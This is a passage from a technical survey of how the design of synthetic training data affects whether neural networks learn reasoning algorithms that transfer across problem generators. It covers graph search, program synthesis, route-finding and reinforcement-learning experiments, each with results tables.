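A looser version of the theory might explain it. The limit may be the number of steps that training can readily teach a network, which could be far lower than the number the network can represent. Vompa and Tammet's results suggest this gap, since their models needed many more layers than the hand-built network to answer deep puzzles directly. This version could also explain why extra layers didn't help on the 20-node graphs, but it is harder to test because no formula gives the limit in advance.

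When a model writes out its steps, it needs to do less at each one. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies a network that writes down each node it visits as it searches a directed graph, backtracking at dead ends. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn this procedure from suitable examples and apply it to new graphs, which fits Enström and colleagues' success with single inference steps. They also show that a version with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps before choosing where to go. With five layers that is 5 steps, compared with 243 under Ye and colleagues' formula, so a limit derived for one network and task may be far off for another.

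### Simplicity and rare cases

Another explanation is that when a shortcut and the algorithm fit the training data about equally well, the network learns whichever is simpler. One measure of simplicity is *sensitivity*, how readily the output changes when a small part of the input does. Ye and colleagues cite theoretical work on a bias towards functions with low sensitivity as a reason why models often learn shortcuts. In the chain 1–2–3–4, deleting the edge between 2 and 3 disconnects nodes 1 and 4, but a rule based on the degrees of those two nodes gives the same answer as before because their degrees don't change.

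Roy and Saparov's experiments fit this explanation loosely. They trained transformers on individual pairs of nodes from one large graph, so the models had to store the graph in their parameters. The models learned low-dimensional grids well, where comparing the coordinates of two nodes shows whether a path exists. They struggled with graphs made of many separate chains, and making the models larger helped less there than on grids.

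A preference for simplicity could explain why BERT and the deeper graph models learned shortcuts even though the algorithm was within their capacity. But it doesn't by itself predict that removing graphs with long paths would help. It would if the removal made degrees a worse guide to the answer, but the removal seems at least as likely to make them a better one, because the two ends of a long path often have few neighbours and so are counterexamples to the degree rule. The capacity and simplicity explanations are compatible. Capacity may determine whether the algorithm can fit the data better than the shortcut, and a preference for simplicity may determine which one a model learns when both fit well.

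Having too few rare cases in the training data could also cause these failures. For example, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained recurrent networks, which apply the same update repeatedly, to start at one node and mark the others as reached in order of distance. Six of 23 training runs produced a network that reproduced every step on all 6,000 training graphs but marked nodes too early on large graphs that were both deep and dense. Unusually high node degrees, which were rare in training, triggered the mistakes, and adding 200 dense graphs to the training set eliminated them. Some networks of other designs failed on both sparse and dense graphs, so rare degrees were not the only cause.

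Rarity is a poor explanation for Ye and colleagues' result, because their fix only removed graphs from the training data. If half of the random graphs had diameters above 9, removing them would double the frequency of each remaining kind. A billion training graphs would then include about six made of two ten-node chains, up from three, and still none made of two ten-node cliques. Yet the model trained on the restricted data improved on both tests.

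Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results when the training changes. The table shows whether the model should learn the algorithm or keep the shortcut if only one explanation is true:

| Change to training | Limited capacity | Preference for simplicity | Too few rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same graphs, but enough layers for all of them | Algorithm | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| No graphs beyond capacity, with degrees equally predictive | Algorithm | Shortcut | Shortcut |
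| Many times more graphs from the same generator | Shortcut | Shortcut | Algorithm |

Ye and colleagues' test of deeper models is close to the experiment in the first row. Those models failed, which is evidence against capacity as the only explanation. Their test of restricted training sets is close to the second row and supports the capacity explanation, but they did not control how well degrees predicted the answer. An experimenter could add this control by fitting a classifier on both training sets to predict the answer from degrees alone, then discarding graphs until the classifier is equally accurate on each set.

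## Designing training data that transfers

Ye and colleagues improved transfer by removing difficult graphs from the training data. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) improved it by adding searches so long that a random generator almost never produces them. Other researchers have balanced the features of their problems, searched for problems that the model gets wrong, or replaced expert solutions with random ones.

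### Three generators for graph search

In Saparov and colleagues' task, each problem is a directed graph without cycles, with a start node and a goal node that can be reached from it. The model must name the next node on a path to the goal. Training went similarly when they wrote each edge as a sentence of the form "if A, then B".

One of their examples has the edges 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3. The start is node 8 and the goal is node 6, so the answer is 3. Node 8 also leads to node 4, and the model has to look two steps ahead to find out which branch contains the goal. The *lookahead* of a problem is

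$$L=\min\left(|P|,\ \max_i|S_i|\right)$$

where P is the path from start to goal, the S are the other paths out of the start that share no later node with P, and the bars count edges. In the example, both branches have two edges, so L is 2. Without the edge 4→1, L would be 1, because one step would show that node 4 is a dead end.

The *naive* generator puts up to 41 nodes in a line and gives each node one to four parents among the earlier ones, most often one. It then shuffles the node numbers and picks a start and a goal at random, trying again if no path joins them. It can produce any graph without cycles in which no node has more than four parents, but the lookahead is typically 1 or 2, and values above 6 are extremely unlikely.

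The *star* generator puts the start at the centre of several chains of equal length and the goal at the end of one of them. The *balanced* generator works from a chosen lookahead:

1. Draw L evenly from 1 to 20 and build a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Attach other chains of at least L edges to the start, so that none of them turns out to be a dead end too early.
3. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would always be the only node without a parent.
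4. Add a few more nodes with up to three parents and three children each, mostly linked to nodes that already have many edges. Otherwise nearly every node would have exactly one parent.
5. Shuffle the node numbers.

Steps 3 and 4 are there only to remove shortcuts. Saparov and colleagues trained a small six-layer transformer on 883 million problems from each generator, and another on balanced problems with lookaheads of at most 12. In the table, the last six columns give accuracy on new balanced problems with a single lookahead:

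| Training data | Naive test | Star test | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

The model trained on naive graphs dropped from 93% accuracy at a lookahead of 4 to 26% at 5. Saparov and colleagues attribute the drop to how rarely problems with a lookahead of 5 occurred in its training data. As lookahead increases further, accuracy rises to about 50%, probably because guessing succeeds more often. With 41 nodes, a lookahead of 5 leaves room for up to seven rival branches, so guessing would average about 25%. At a lookahead of 14 or more, there is room for only one rival, so guessing gives 50%.

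The model trained on star graphs could do long searches but scored only 65% on naive graphs, where the searches are short. Saparov and colleagues don't explain this. No node in a star graph has two parents, while about three in eight nodes in a naive graph have two or more, so the model may never have learned to handle paths that merge. If so, the model trained on balanced graphs learned this from the few extra nodes in those graphs.

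The model trained on the full balanced data scored 99% on naive graphs, the same as the model trained on naive graphs, so the transfer gap was zero. It also scored at least 96% at every lookahead from 1 to 20.

### The algorithm inside the network

Saparov and colleagues also examined how the network computed its answers, because a model can score well on several generators without having learned to search. They suspected that it used an algorithm they call *path merging*. In this algorithm, the network stores, for each node, a set of nodes that can be reached from it. In every layer, this set absorbs the set of one of the farthest nodes it contains. In the chain 1→2→3→4→5, node 1 might begin with {1, 2} and node 2 with {2, 3}, which merge to give node 1 the set {1, 2, 3}. If node 3 has meanwhile collected {3, 4, 5}, the next merge gives node 1 the whole chain. The distance covered can double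 with each merge, so it can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

To look for this algorithm, they used a procedure that did not assume it in advance:

1. Run the network on one problem. Change each attention weight in the last layer, which controls how much one position copies from another, and note which changes lower the score of the network's answer.
2. Trace the weights that matter back through the earlier layers in the same way.
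3. Replace the node numbers in the input one at a time, and blank out the positions one at a time, to find which parts of the input each of these weights depends on.
4. Join the results into a diagram of what the network copied, from where, and on what basis.

A problem counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the path from start to goal through to the answer. Across 2,000 problems, path merging explained almost all of the trained networks' answers, but the analysis did not find it in an untrained network. The analysis discards copying steps that don't fit the pattern, so the trained networks may also use other procedures.

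Path merging also helps explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed beyond about 14. Starting from single edges, a network can cover a distance of 16 with four merges and 32 with five. A six-layer network therefore has more layers than it needs when no search is longer than 12, and training doesn't reward it for merging the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues found that many of its merges were indeed smaller than they could have been, so the network applied a correct method only as far as its training problems required.

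Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each maximum graph size, each from a different random seed. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the training data within 236 million problems shrank towards zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers found no clear relationship between a network's size and how much training it needed to succeed.

Writing out the steps helped the networks only in part. With three layers, they could learn a written search that backtracks at dead ends, but they still struggled as the graphs grew. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that two layers can learn such a search assumes idealised training on data in which every renumbering of a graph is equally likely, and it doesn't establish how long ordinary training would take. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not give them robust search abilities, but their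 networks were very small, and they acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

### Why this constructed data transferred

Like the constructed syllogism generator, the balanced generator creates a path of a chosen length and surrounds it with other material. Yet the model trained on the constructed syllogisms did no better than chance on random problems.

Unlike the constructed syllogisms, which left out the shortest contradictions, the balanced data include the shortest searches. Searches with a lookahead of 1 or 2 dominate the naive graphs and make up a tenth of the balanced data, or about 88 million problems. Leaving out the shortest contradictions accounts for less than half of the syllogisms' transfer gap.

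The form of the question may matter more. In graph search the goal is always reachable, so every problem from either generator has a path, and designing the balanced generator did not require choosing what a problem without a solution should look like. The constructed syllogism data, by contrast, also needed satisfiable problems, and these were all near misses.

The graph networks also trained on far more problems, 883 million compared with tens of thousands for RoBERTa, and they started from scratch, while RoBERTa had already trained on ordinary text. Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would train the graph network on only 60,000 balanced problems. The other would add training problems with unreachable goals, all made by reversing one edge of a planted path, and then test the model on random graphs whose goals are unreachable for other reasons. If only the second experiment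 reproduced the syllogism failure, the cause would be how the builder made the negative examples.

Adding long searches is consistent with the advice of Ye and colleagues to remove graphs beyond the network's capacity. Path merging could cover a lookahead of 20 in six layers, but the naive data contained too few such problems. The paths that Ye and colleagues removed were too long for their networks to follow at all. Both results support spreading the difficulty up to the network's limit and no further. In both studies, models trained with a lower cap on difficulty soon failed on longer searches.

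If no formula gives the limit, a dataset builder can estimate it by training a model on problems spread evenly across difficulty levels and finding the level at which accuracy stays near chance even with many examples.

A network that repeats one layer can run it more times on harder problems. Yang and colleagues trained such networks on random 128-node graphs with two, three or four repetitions. Networks trained with more repetitions worked on new graphs over a wider range of repetition counts, but more repetitions can make training much slower.

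### Evening out several features

Saparov and colleagues evened out a single variable, while Shin and colleagues evened out several in Karel, a task where the model writes robot programs from example grids. They kept the training programs but generated new grids, spreading four variables as evenly as possible across the grids: size, the share of squares with walls, the share with markers, and the number of markers per marked square.

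Shin and colleagues then made 12 narrow test sets, each fixing a particular combination of walls and markers. The original model averaged about 11% on these, and the model trained on evened-out grids averaged about 70%. The researchers also trained models on single narrow sets. These usually scored between 60% and 70% on their own kind of grid and very low on the others. The model trained on evened-out grids did about as well on each test set as the model trained only on that kind of grid, despite its wider range of training data.

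The gains were smaller in a simpler task, working out the last digit of expressions such as 5+4*(2+3). Shin and colleagues took two common generators and evened out the distribution of one feature at a time, such as length or bracket depth. On a mixture of four kinds of expression, this raised accuracy by an average of 5.0 points for one generator (from 78.3%) and 2.8 points for the other (from 83.8%).

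Evening out the grids still left most of a set of 36 Karel exercises written for students unsolved. The model trained on the original grids solved four, and the model trained on evened-out grids solved seven. The exercises showed fewer examples than the five both models were trained to take. After Shin and colleagues varied the number of examples during training, the model with the original grids solved 12 and the one with evened-out grids solved 11, so the number of examples mattered more than the grids on these exercises.

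Another test exposed an unintended gap in the training data. Programs made only of actions, with no loops or conditions, should be the easiest to write, and the original model solved 99% of them in the usual test. But on newly generated ones, it solved 16% of programs with a single action and 73% of those with eight. Every program in the original data had at least two actions, including at least one that moved the robot. Shin and colleagues added 20,000 action-only programs of each length from 1 to 20, but accuracy rose only from 16% to 20% on single actions and from 30% to 42% on two actions. Some other difference between the datasets must therefore account for most of the failure.

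### Searching for problems the model gets wrong

Builders can only even out features they have thought of. In *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, Suh and Timen (2020) used a search to find the weaknesses instead. They worked with DeepCoder, a small language for manipulating lists of whole numbers. Their model's task is to produce any program that fits a few given inputs and outputs.

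The builder still has to choose which generator settings to search. Suh and Timen used four: the smallest and largest number, and the shortest and longest list. The search works like this:

1. Start with a population of random settings.
2. Draw 100 problems with each setting and measure how many the current model fails.
3. Keep the settings with the most failures and make slightly altered copies of them.
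4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Add problems from the worst setting to the training data, retrain the model, and start again.

They began with 140,000 problems from the usual generator and added 160,000 over 20 rounds. For comparison, they trained the same model on 300,000 problems from each of three other sources: the usual generator, Shin and colleagues' method, and a generator that favours numbers near zero. The table gives accuracy on five-line programs. The last two tests contain only positive numbers, which people tend to choose when they write examples by hand.

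| Training data | Usual | Evened out | Near zero | 1 to 10 | Mixed positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 94.6% | 95.8% | 18.8% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Evened out | 95.4% | 97.6% | 21.8% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Near zero | 51.8% | 49.8% | 97.4% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Found by search | 94.0% | 94.0% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 75.4% |

The model trained on problems from the search was the only one that did well on all of the first three tests, and it was the best on both tests with positive numbers. On the mixed positive numbers, it led at every program length up to 14 lines. At 14 lines, it solved 45.6% of the problems, and the next best model solved 34.8%.

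Evening out the chosen features did little in DeepCoder because many programs reject most inputs, which leaves little freedom to vary the inputs. For example, a program that drops the odd numbers from a list and returns the first remaining number has no answer for a list of odd numbers. Shin and colleagues' method brought the chosen features only about 11% closer to an even spread. In Karel, where the builder can vary the grids much more freely, it brought the share of squares with markers 94% closer to an even spread.

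Nobody trained a comparison model on an equal mixture of data from the usual and near-zero generators. This simple baseline might have done as well on the first three tests without any search.

Suh and Timen also used the search to build a test for each trained model from the settings on which it did worst. The model trained on the usual data scored 6% on its test, the evened-out model 9%, the near-zero model 51% and the model trained on the search's problems 81%. Because the four tests differ, the scores don't rank the models precisely. They aren't true worst cases either, since the last model scored 70% on the numbers from 1 to 10, which the search didn't cover.

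In Karel, the search model did no better than the evened-out model on versions of Shin and colleagues' 12 narrow test sets, where both averaged 62.5%. On the usual test, the search model scored 62.6% and the evened-out model 60.7%, compared with 73.4% for the original model. Both methods therefore improved transfer but lowered the score on the original distribution by more than ten points.

Suh and Timen had to rebuild Shin and colleagues' 12 tests from their description. The original model averaged 29.6% on the rebuilt tests, compared with 10.7% on the originals, and they could not explain the difference. Small details of a generator can evidently change a transfer score almost threefold, so builders should publish the test problems as well as the description of how to generate them.

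### When random data did better

Purposeful examples can leave out situations that random ones include. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". They trained one model on shortest paths, a second on shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

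By the usual measures all three were excellent. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues then simulated detours by occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The destination always remained within reach. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
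|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-walk model was trained on 91 million sequences, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-path model, and had about 17 times as many parameters. The traffic model was as large as the random-walk model and was trained on 31 million sequences, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-path model. The kind of route therefore seems to matter more than the size of the model, although an experiment with equal amounts of data would settle the question.

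A likely reason is that the model trained on shortest paths had little practice continuing from intersections that no sensible route to the destination would pass through, and a detour puts it at such an intersection. Random walks pass through many of them. The detour test is therefore closer to the random-walk training data, and it doesn't measure whether the model trained on random walks finds short routes.

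Even the model trained on random walks did not learn the map completely. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The random-walk model treated the two routes alike in only half the cases, and the shortest-path model in 10%.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games and one trained on artificially generated games both played legally when they chose all their own moves. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' own, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally, while the other completed 97%. Vafa and colleagues took these models from earlier research, so they did not control how much data each was trained on.

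In both studies, the better training set gave the model frequent practice in the situations that the test required. Random sampling doesn't always provide that practice. On a fixed map, random walks reach the same places by many different routes. But random graphs rarely require a long search, which is why they produced the worst failures in Saparov and colleagues' experiment.

### Choosing a method and testing it

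The right change to the training data depends on why the model failed, so the table matches changes to what the coverage audit, the balancing tests and the accuracy at each difficulty show. The results in the last column come from different tasks, so they indicate only that a method has worked on some task.

| Finding | First change to try | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of problem is missing | Add a few hundred examples of it | 300 barrier examples raised accuracy from 35% to 89% |
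| Long problems are rare, but the network has enough layers | Spread difficulty evenly, including the easiest level | Accuracy at a lookahead of 5 was 100% instead of 26% |
| Long problems are common, but accuracy on them stays near chance | Remove the longest, or train on single steps | Both worked, on graph connectivity and on SimpleLogic |
| A known feature predicts the answer | Add edited problems with the opposite answer | Gains on SimpleLogic only when training included written proofs |
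| A feature has a narrow range of values | Even it out | The average on narrow Karel tests rose from 11% to 70% |
| No feature stands out | Search the generator's settings for failures | Accuracy on near-zero numbers was 89% instead of 19% |
| All examples follow good solutions | Add random ones | 100% of routes survived 10% detours, instead of 8% |

If several findings apply, it makes sense to fill gaps in coverage first, because this usually takes little effort and the other methods can't easily make up for the gaps. Rejection sampling, for instance, can only even out values the generator already produces.

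Each of these methods can also overfit to the generators that the builder had in mind. A model trained on a mixture of the two SimpleLogic generators did well on both and still failed when Zhang and colleagues slightly altered one of them. The final test should therefore come from a generator that played no part in the design:

1. Before changing the training data, set aside one generator that follows the same rules but builds its problems differently. Ideally someone else writes it, and the designer does not look at its problems or at any scores on them.
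2. Use the remaining generators for diagnosis and for choosing between methods.
3. Train on the old and the new data with the same number of problems, the same settings and several random seeds. If the new data combine several changes, also train with each change left out, to find out which ones matter.
4. Test the finished models on the held-out generator once. Report accuracy for each answer and each level of difficulty, next to the score for guessing and the score of a model trained on the held-out generator itself.
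5. Report any loss on the original test as well, since evening out cost more than ten points in one of the Karel experiments.

Some of the successes do not fully meet this standard. Saparov and colleagues never trained their balanced model on naive graphs, but they designed the balanced generator with the naive generator's weaknesses in mind. Suh and Timen's tests with positive numbers come closer, because the search could not produce those exact distributions, but the same two people designed both the search and the tests.

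If a model trained on the new data fails the final test, the builder can use the held-out problems to find out why. The generator that produced those problems will then have influenced the design, so the next version needs a new generator for its final test.

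## Transfer between generators in language models

Most of the models described so far were small and answered without writing out their reasoning. Developers first train current language models on huge amounts of text (*pretraining*), then train many of them further by reinforcement learning, often on problems that a program generates and checks. These models usually write out their steps before answering (*chain-of-thought*). Written steps narrowed the transfer gap on SimpleLogic, so current models might avoid the failures of BERT and RoBERTa.

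In *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks only the final answers. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, all the rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. In supervised training, by contrast, the model can learn something from any labelled problem, even one it never solves.

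### Simple problems help with hard ones

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, worked out how this changes the kind of data a model needs. Each problem in their main task lists the edges of two separate chains of n nodes each and names a starting node on one of them. The model writes nodes one at a time until it writes the last node of either chain, and it earns a reward only if that node is on the same chain as the starting node.

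Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every such problem without writing intermediate steps. With written steps, one layer is enough, because the model can follow one edge at a time. The reward does not favour this efficient method, because the model could also move back and forth along the correct chain and receive the same reward.

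Whether training finds any method depends on how far from the end the problems start. Suppose an untrained model has a 30% chance at each step of jumping to some distant node on either chain. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Let h be the probability of at least one jump, and let S be the success rate when there is none. The overall success rate is then

$$(1-h)\,S+\frac{h}{2}$$

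From 14 steps away, the model avoids jumping with a probability of at most 0.7¹⁴, or 0.7%. Its success rate therefore stays within 0.34 percentage points of 50%, however good its other steps are, and the rewards give little information about which steps are good. From two steps away, it can avoid jumping up to 49% of the time, so moving forward noticeably increases its expected reward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two theorems about a simplified one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for moving forward. The first covers training sets in which a share c of the problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), every step the model takes is forward with probability at least 1 − ε, even on problems that start farther from the end than any in training. The proof also restricts the remaining training problems, probably unnecessarily.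 The second theorem covers training sets in which every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. In that case, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

An experiment without most of the simplifications agreed with the first theorem. After training on 12-node chains with starting nodes at most four steps from the end, the model solved every test problem, including those that started 11 steps away.

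Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two pretrained models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, on shuffled lists of equations. A tiny example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = x₁ + 1 and x₃ = x₁ + x₂, where even sums count as 0 and odd sums as 1. Here x₂ is 0, so x₃ is 1. The actual problems had 15 variables, and their depth was the length of the longest chain of equations leading to the answer. The table gives accuracy on problems of depth 14, where guessing would score 50%:

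| Depths in training | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Both models scored above 90% on the test after training only on shallower problems, so the test problems were not too hard for them. But they scored near chance after training on exactly the kind of problem in the test. The transfer gap is therefore negative, about −39 points for Qwen and −48 for Llama.

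Mixing depths also makes the training data more varied. To separate the effect of variety from the effect of including simple problems, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared training sets with three difficulty levels each. Qwen scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. Variety without simple problems did not help, and training only on very simple problems did not work either.

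How simple the problems must be depends on what the model can already do. In another experiment, a model with 100 million parameters was pretrained on worked solutions with two to ten arithmetic operations. After reinforcement learning on problems with 20 operations, it solved 43% of such problems at least once in 128 attempts. When the reinforcement learning problems instead had 10 to 20 operations, it solved 85%. Ten-operation problems would hardly be simple for an untrained model, but this one had already seen solutions of that length in pretraining.

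These results differ from those of Schlegel and colleagues, whose RoBERTa model learned long proofs without training on any short ones. That model had a correct label for every problem, whereas in reinforcement learning, leaving out the easy problems can prevent a model from learning the hard ones at all. Both experiments varied the difficulty of problems from one generator, so neither shows what happens when a different program builds the problems.

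### Problems that the model never solves

In the equation task, a model can earn rewards by guessing, but it may earn none when answers are harder to guess. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen 3, with 4 billion parameters, failed to solve in 64 attempts. It rewrote each problem in easier formats with the same answer: multiple choice with four or ten options, and a partly hidden answer such as "1_ _" for 101. The model still had to write out the full answer.

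With four options, accuracy rose from zero to 33.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The training procedure starts every problem in this format and moves it to the next one when at least half of the model's attempts succeed. The last format is the original question. Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO on the original questions and tested both on five other benchmarks as well. The table gives accuracy on the original problems and the average over the other five:

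| Training | Qwen 3, originals | Qwen 3, others | Llama 3.2, originals | Llama 3.2, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.1% | 0% | 15.9% |
| Original format only | 6.4% | 39.4% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Easier formats first | 10.1% | 47.1% | 8.6% | 19.6% |

Some of the gain on the originals may come from remembered answers, since Chen and colleagues describe only the other five benchmarks as held out. Remembering these answers can't explain the gain of about four points on those five.

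Training on one easier format was not enough in a separate experiment, which used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions. The model scored 15.7% on a hard mathematics test before training, 14.8% after training on four-option questions alone, 16.2% after training on partly hidden answers alone, and 18.4% after training on both. This may be the same problem as with generators, because a model that practises on one format can adapt to that format.

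Selecting problems that a model never solves also selects defective ones. Of 8,922 such problems, Chen and colleagues kept only the 958 for which the majority answer from GPT-5.4, a stronger model, matched the official answer. Some of the discarded problems were incomplete or had wrong official answers, though the filter presumably also removed some valid problems that were too hard for GPT-5.4.

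### Learning the steps and combining them

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model trained on single operations on data structures can combine them. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem adds two steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

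One copy of Qwen 3 was trained on single steps and another on combinations, both by reinforcement learning. The first copy improved on single steps but gained little on combinations, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. The second improved on combinations and did about as well as the first on single steps. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B showed the same asymmetry.

He and colleagues explain it with a version of the ratio bound for changes of generator. Let ε be the error rate on single-step training problems, and let q(c) be the share of those problems that present situation c. Let μₜ(c) be the probability that c arises at step t of a combined problem, given no earlier mistakes. Then

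$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\le \varepsilon\cdot\max_c\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

For a problem with T steps that the model can reach without a mistake, the ratio is at least T. Even if the single-step problems match the situations perfectly, a 1% error rate guarantees only that at most 30% of 30-step problems fail. The guarantee is weaker if some situations are rare in training, and there is no guarantee if one is missing. For example, a branching problem may require the model to choose between several next steps, and no single-step problem includes that choice.

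Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, obtained better results from short combinations. They trained Qwen 3, again with 4 billion parameters, on five operations such as reversing a sequence of symbols or removing duplicates. The table gives accuracy by the number of operations in the test problem:

| Training problems | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
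|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, with written steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three operations, with written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three operations, answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, the 91.8% in the first row would imply a score of 77% on problems with nine operations. The actual score was 22.3%, so individual steps must have been harder in longer problems, perhaps because they involved situations missing from the training data.

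The model also coped when one operation appeared in training only by itself, while the others also appeared in combinations. It scored between 67% and 87% on nine-operation problems, depending on the operation. Its written steps included the current sequence and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy on seven-operation problems fell from 85% to 68%. In Enström and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary program kept the record, so Liang and colleagues' result is better evidence that a language model can keep the record itself.

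### Changing the inputs but not the rules

He and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to changing the generator. In a binary search tree, smaller values go to the left of a node and larger ones to the right, so insertion order determines the tree's shape. Inserting 2, 1, 3 gives a balanced tree, while 1, 2, 3 gives a chain. A setting in the generator controls how lopsided the trees tend to be. In a second task, the model connects two numbered nodes if their values differ by more than a threshold. The threshold was 30 in training and ranged from 10 (dense graphs) to 50 (sparse graphs) in the tests.

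The model trained on combined problems outperformed the untrained model at every setting of both generators, but its lead was smaller on lopsided trees and sparse graphs. Since nobody trained a model on those settings, the smaller lead could reflect harder problems as well as poorer transfer. These changes in settings were also milder than the change from random to constructed syllogisms, because the generator's procedure stayed the same.

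Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, include the missing comparison. Their puzzles imitate ARC, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. A separate program generates examples for each rule. Nishat and colleagues trained three pretrained models by supervised fine-tuning on either small grids (up to 15×15) or large ones (above 16×16), with the same 123 rules:

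| Model | Small test, trained on small | Small test, trained on large | Large test, trained on large | Large test, trained on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 68.5% | 51.4% | 65.0% | 24.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 MoE (14.3 billion, 2.7 billion active) | 53.1% | 36.4% | 42.4% | 12.7% |
| T5Gemma (about 2 billion) | 64.4% | 45.0% | 33.9% | 5.9% |

The transfer gap is 17 to 19 points on small grids and 28 to 41 points on large ones. Nishat and colleagues instead compare each model's scores on the two tests, and note that T5Gemma, after training on large grids, did better on small grids than on large ones. T5Gemma scores higher on small grids because they are easier for it, and its transfer gap is like those of the other models.

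Large grids also make prompts much longer, which may account for some of the loss. Even so, pretraining did not prevent a large gap when the rules stayed the same. Asking the models to write a Python program that applies the rule, instead of producing the finished grid, raised accuracy on the ordinary test from 44% to 52% for Qwen 3 and from 34% to 59% for the MoE model. Working out the rule is evidently a separate difficulty from applying it without mistakes.

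Scores fell much further on the original ARC puzzles, from 54.4% to at most 3.5% for Qwen 3. These puzzles differ in rules and difficulty as well as source, so this drop is weaker evidence about transfer between generators.

Pretrained models can also differ sharply on the same task. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned T5 solved 97% of new block-moving puzzles like those in training and 81% of puzzles outside the training range. GPT-2 solved 21% to 25% of the first kind and none of the second.

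He and colleagues found good transfer after reinforcement learning, while Nishat and colleagues found poor transfer after supervised fine-tuning. The training method may partly explain the difference. When He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked solutions written from templates, it did well at the sizes seen in training but much worse on larger problems. Their model trained by reinforcement learning did better on those larger problems. But the two studies used different tasks and different shifts between training and test data. Applying both training methods to the same grid puzzles would show how much the method matters.

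### Chain-of-thought and the training distribution

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. They trained models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places away in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate result before the answer.

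In one experiment, the training data contained every pair of operations except moving the first letter twice. The model got 100% of new problems right on familiar pairs and 0.01% on the missing pair. Its intermediate results for the missing pair were all correct, so it went wrong at the second operation. In the training data, whenever the first operation moved the first letter, the second was the alphabet shift, so a model that always applied the shift there would make no mistakes in training. Zhao and colleagues report that the models imitated the most similar pair they had seen.

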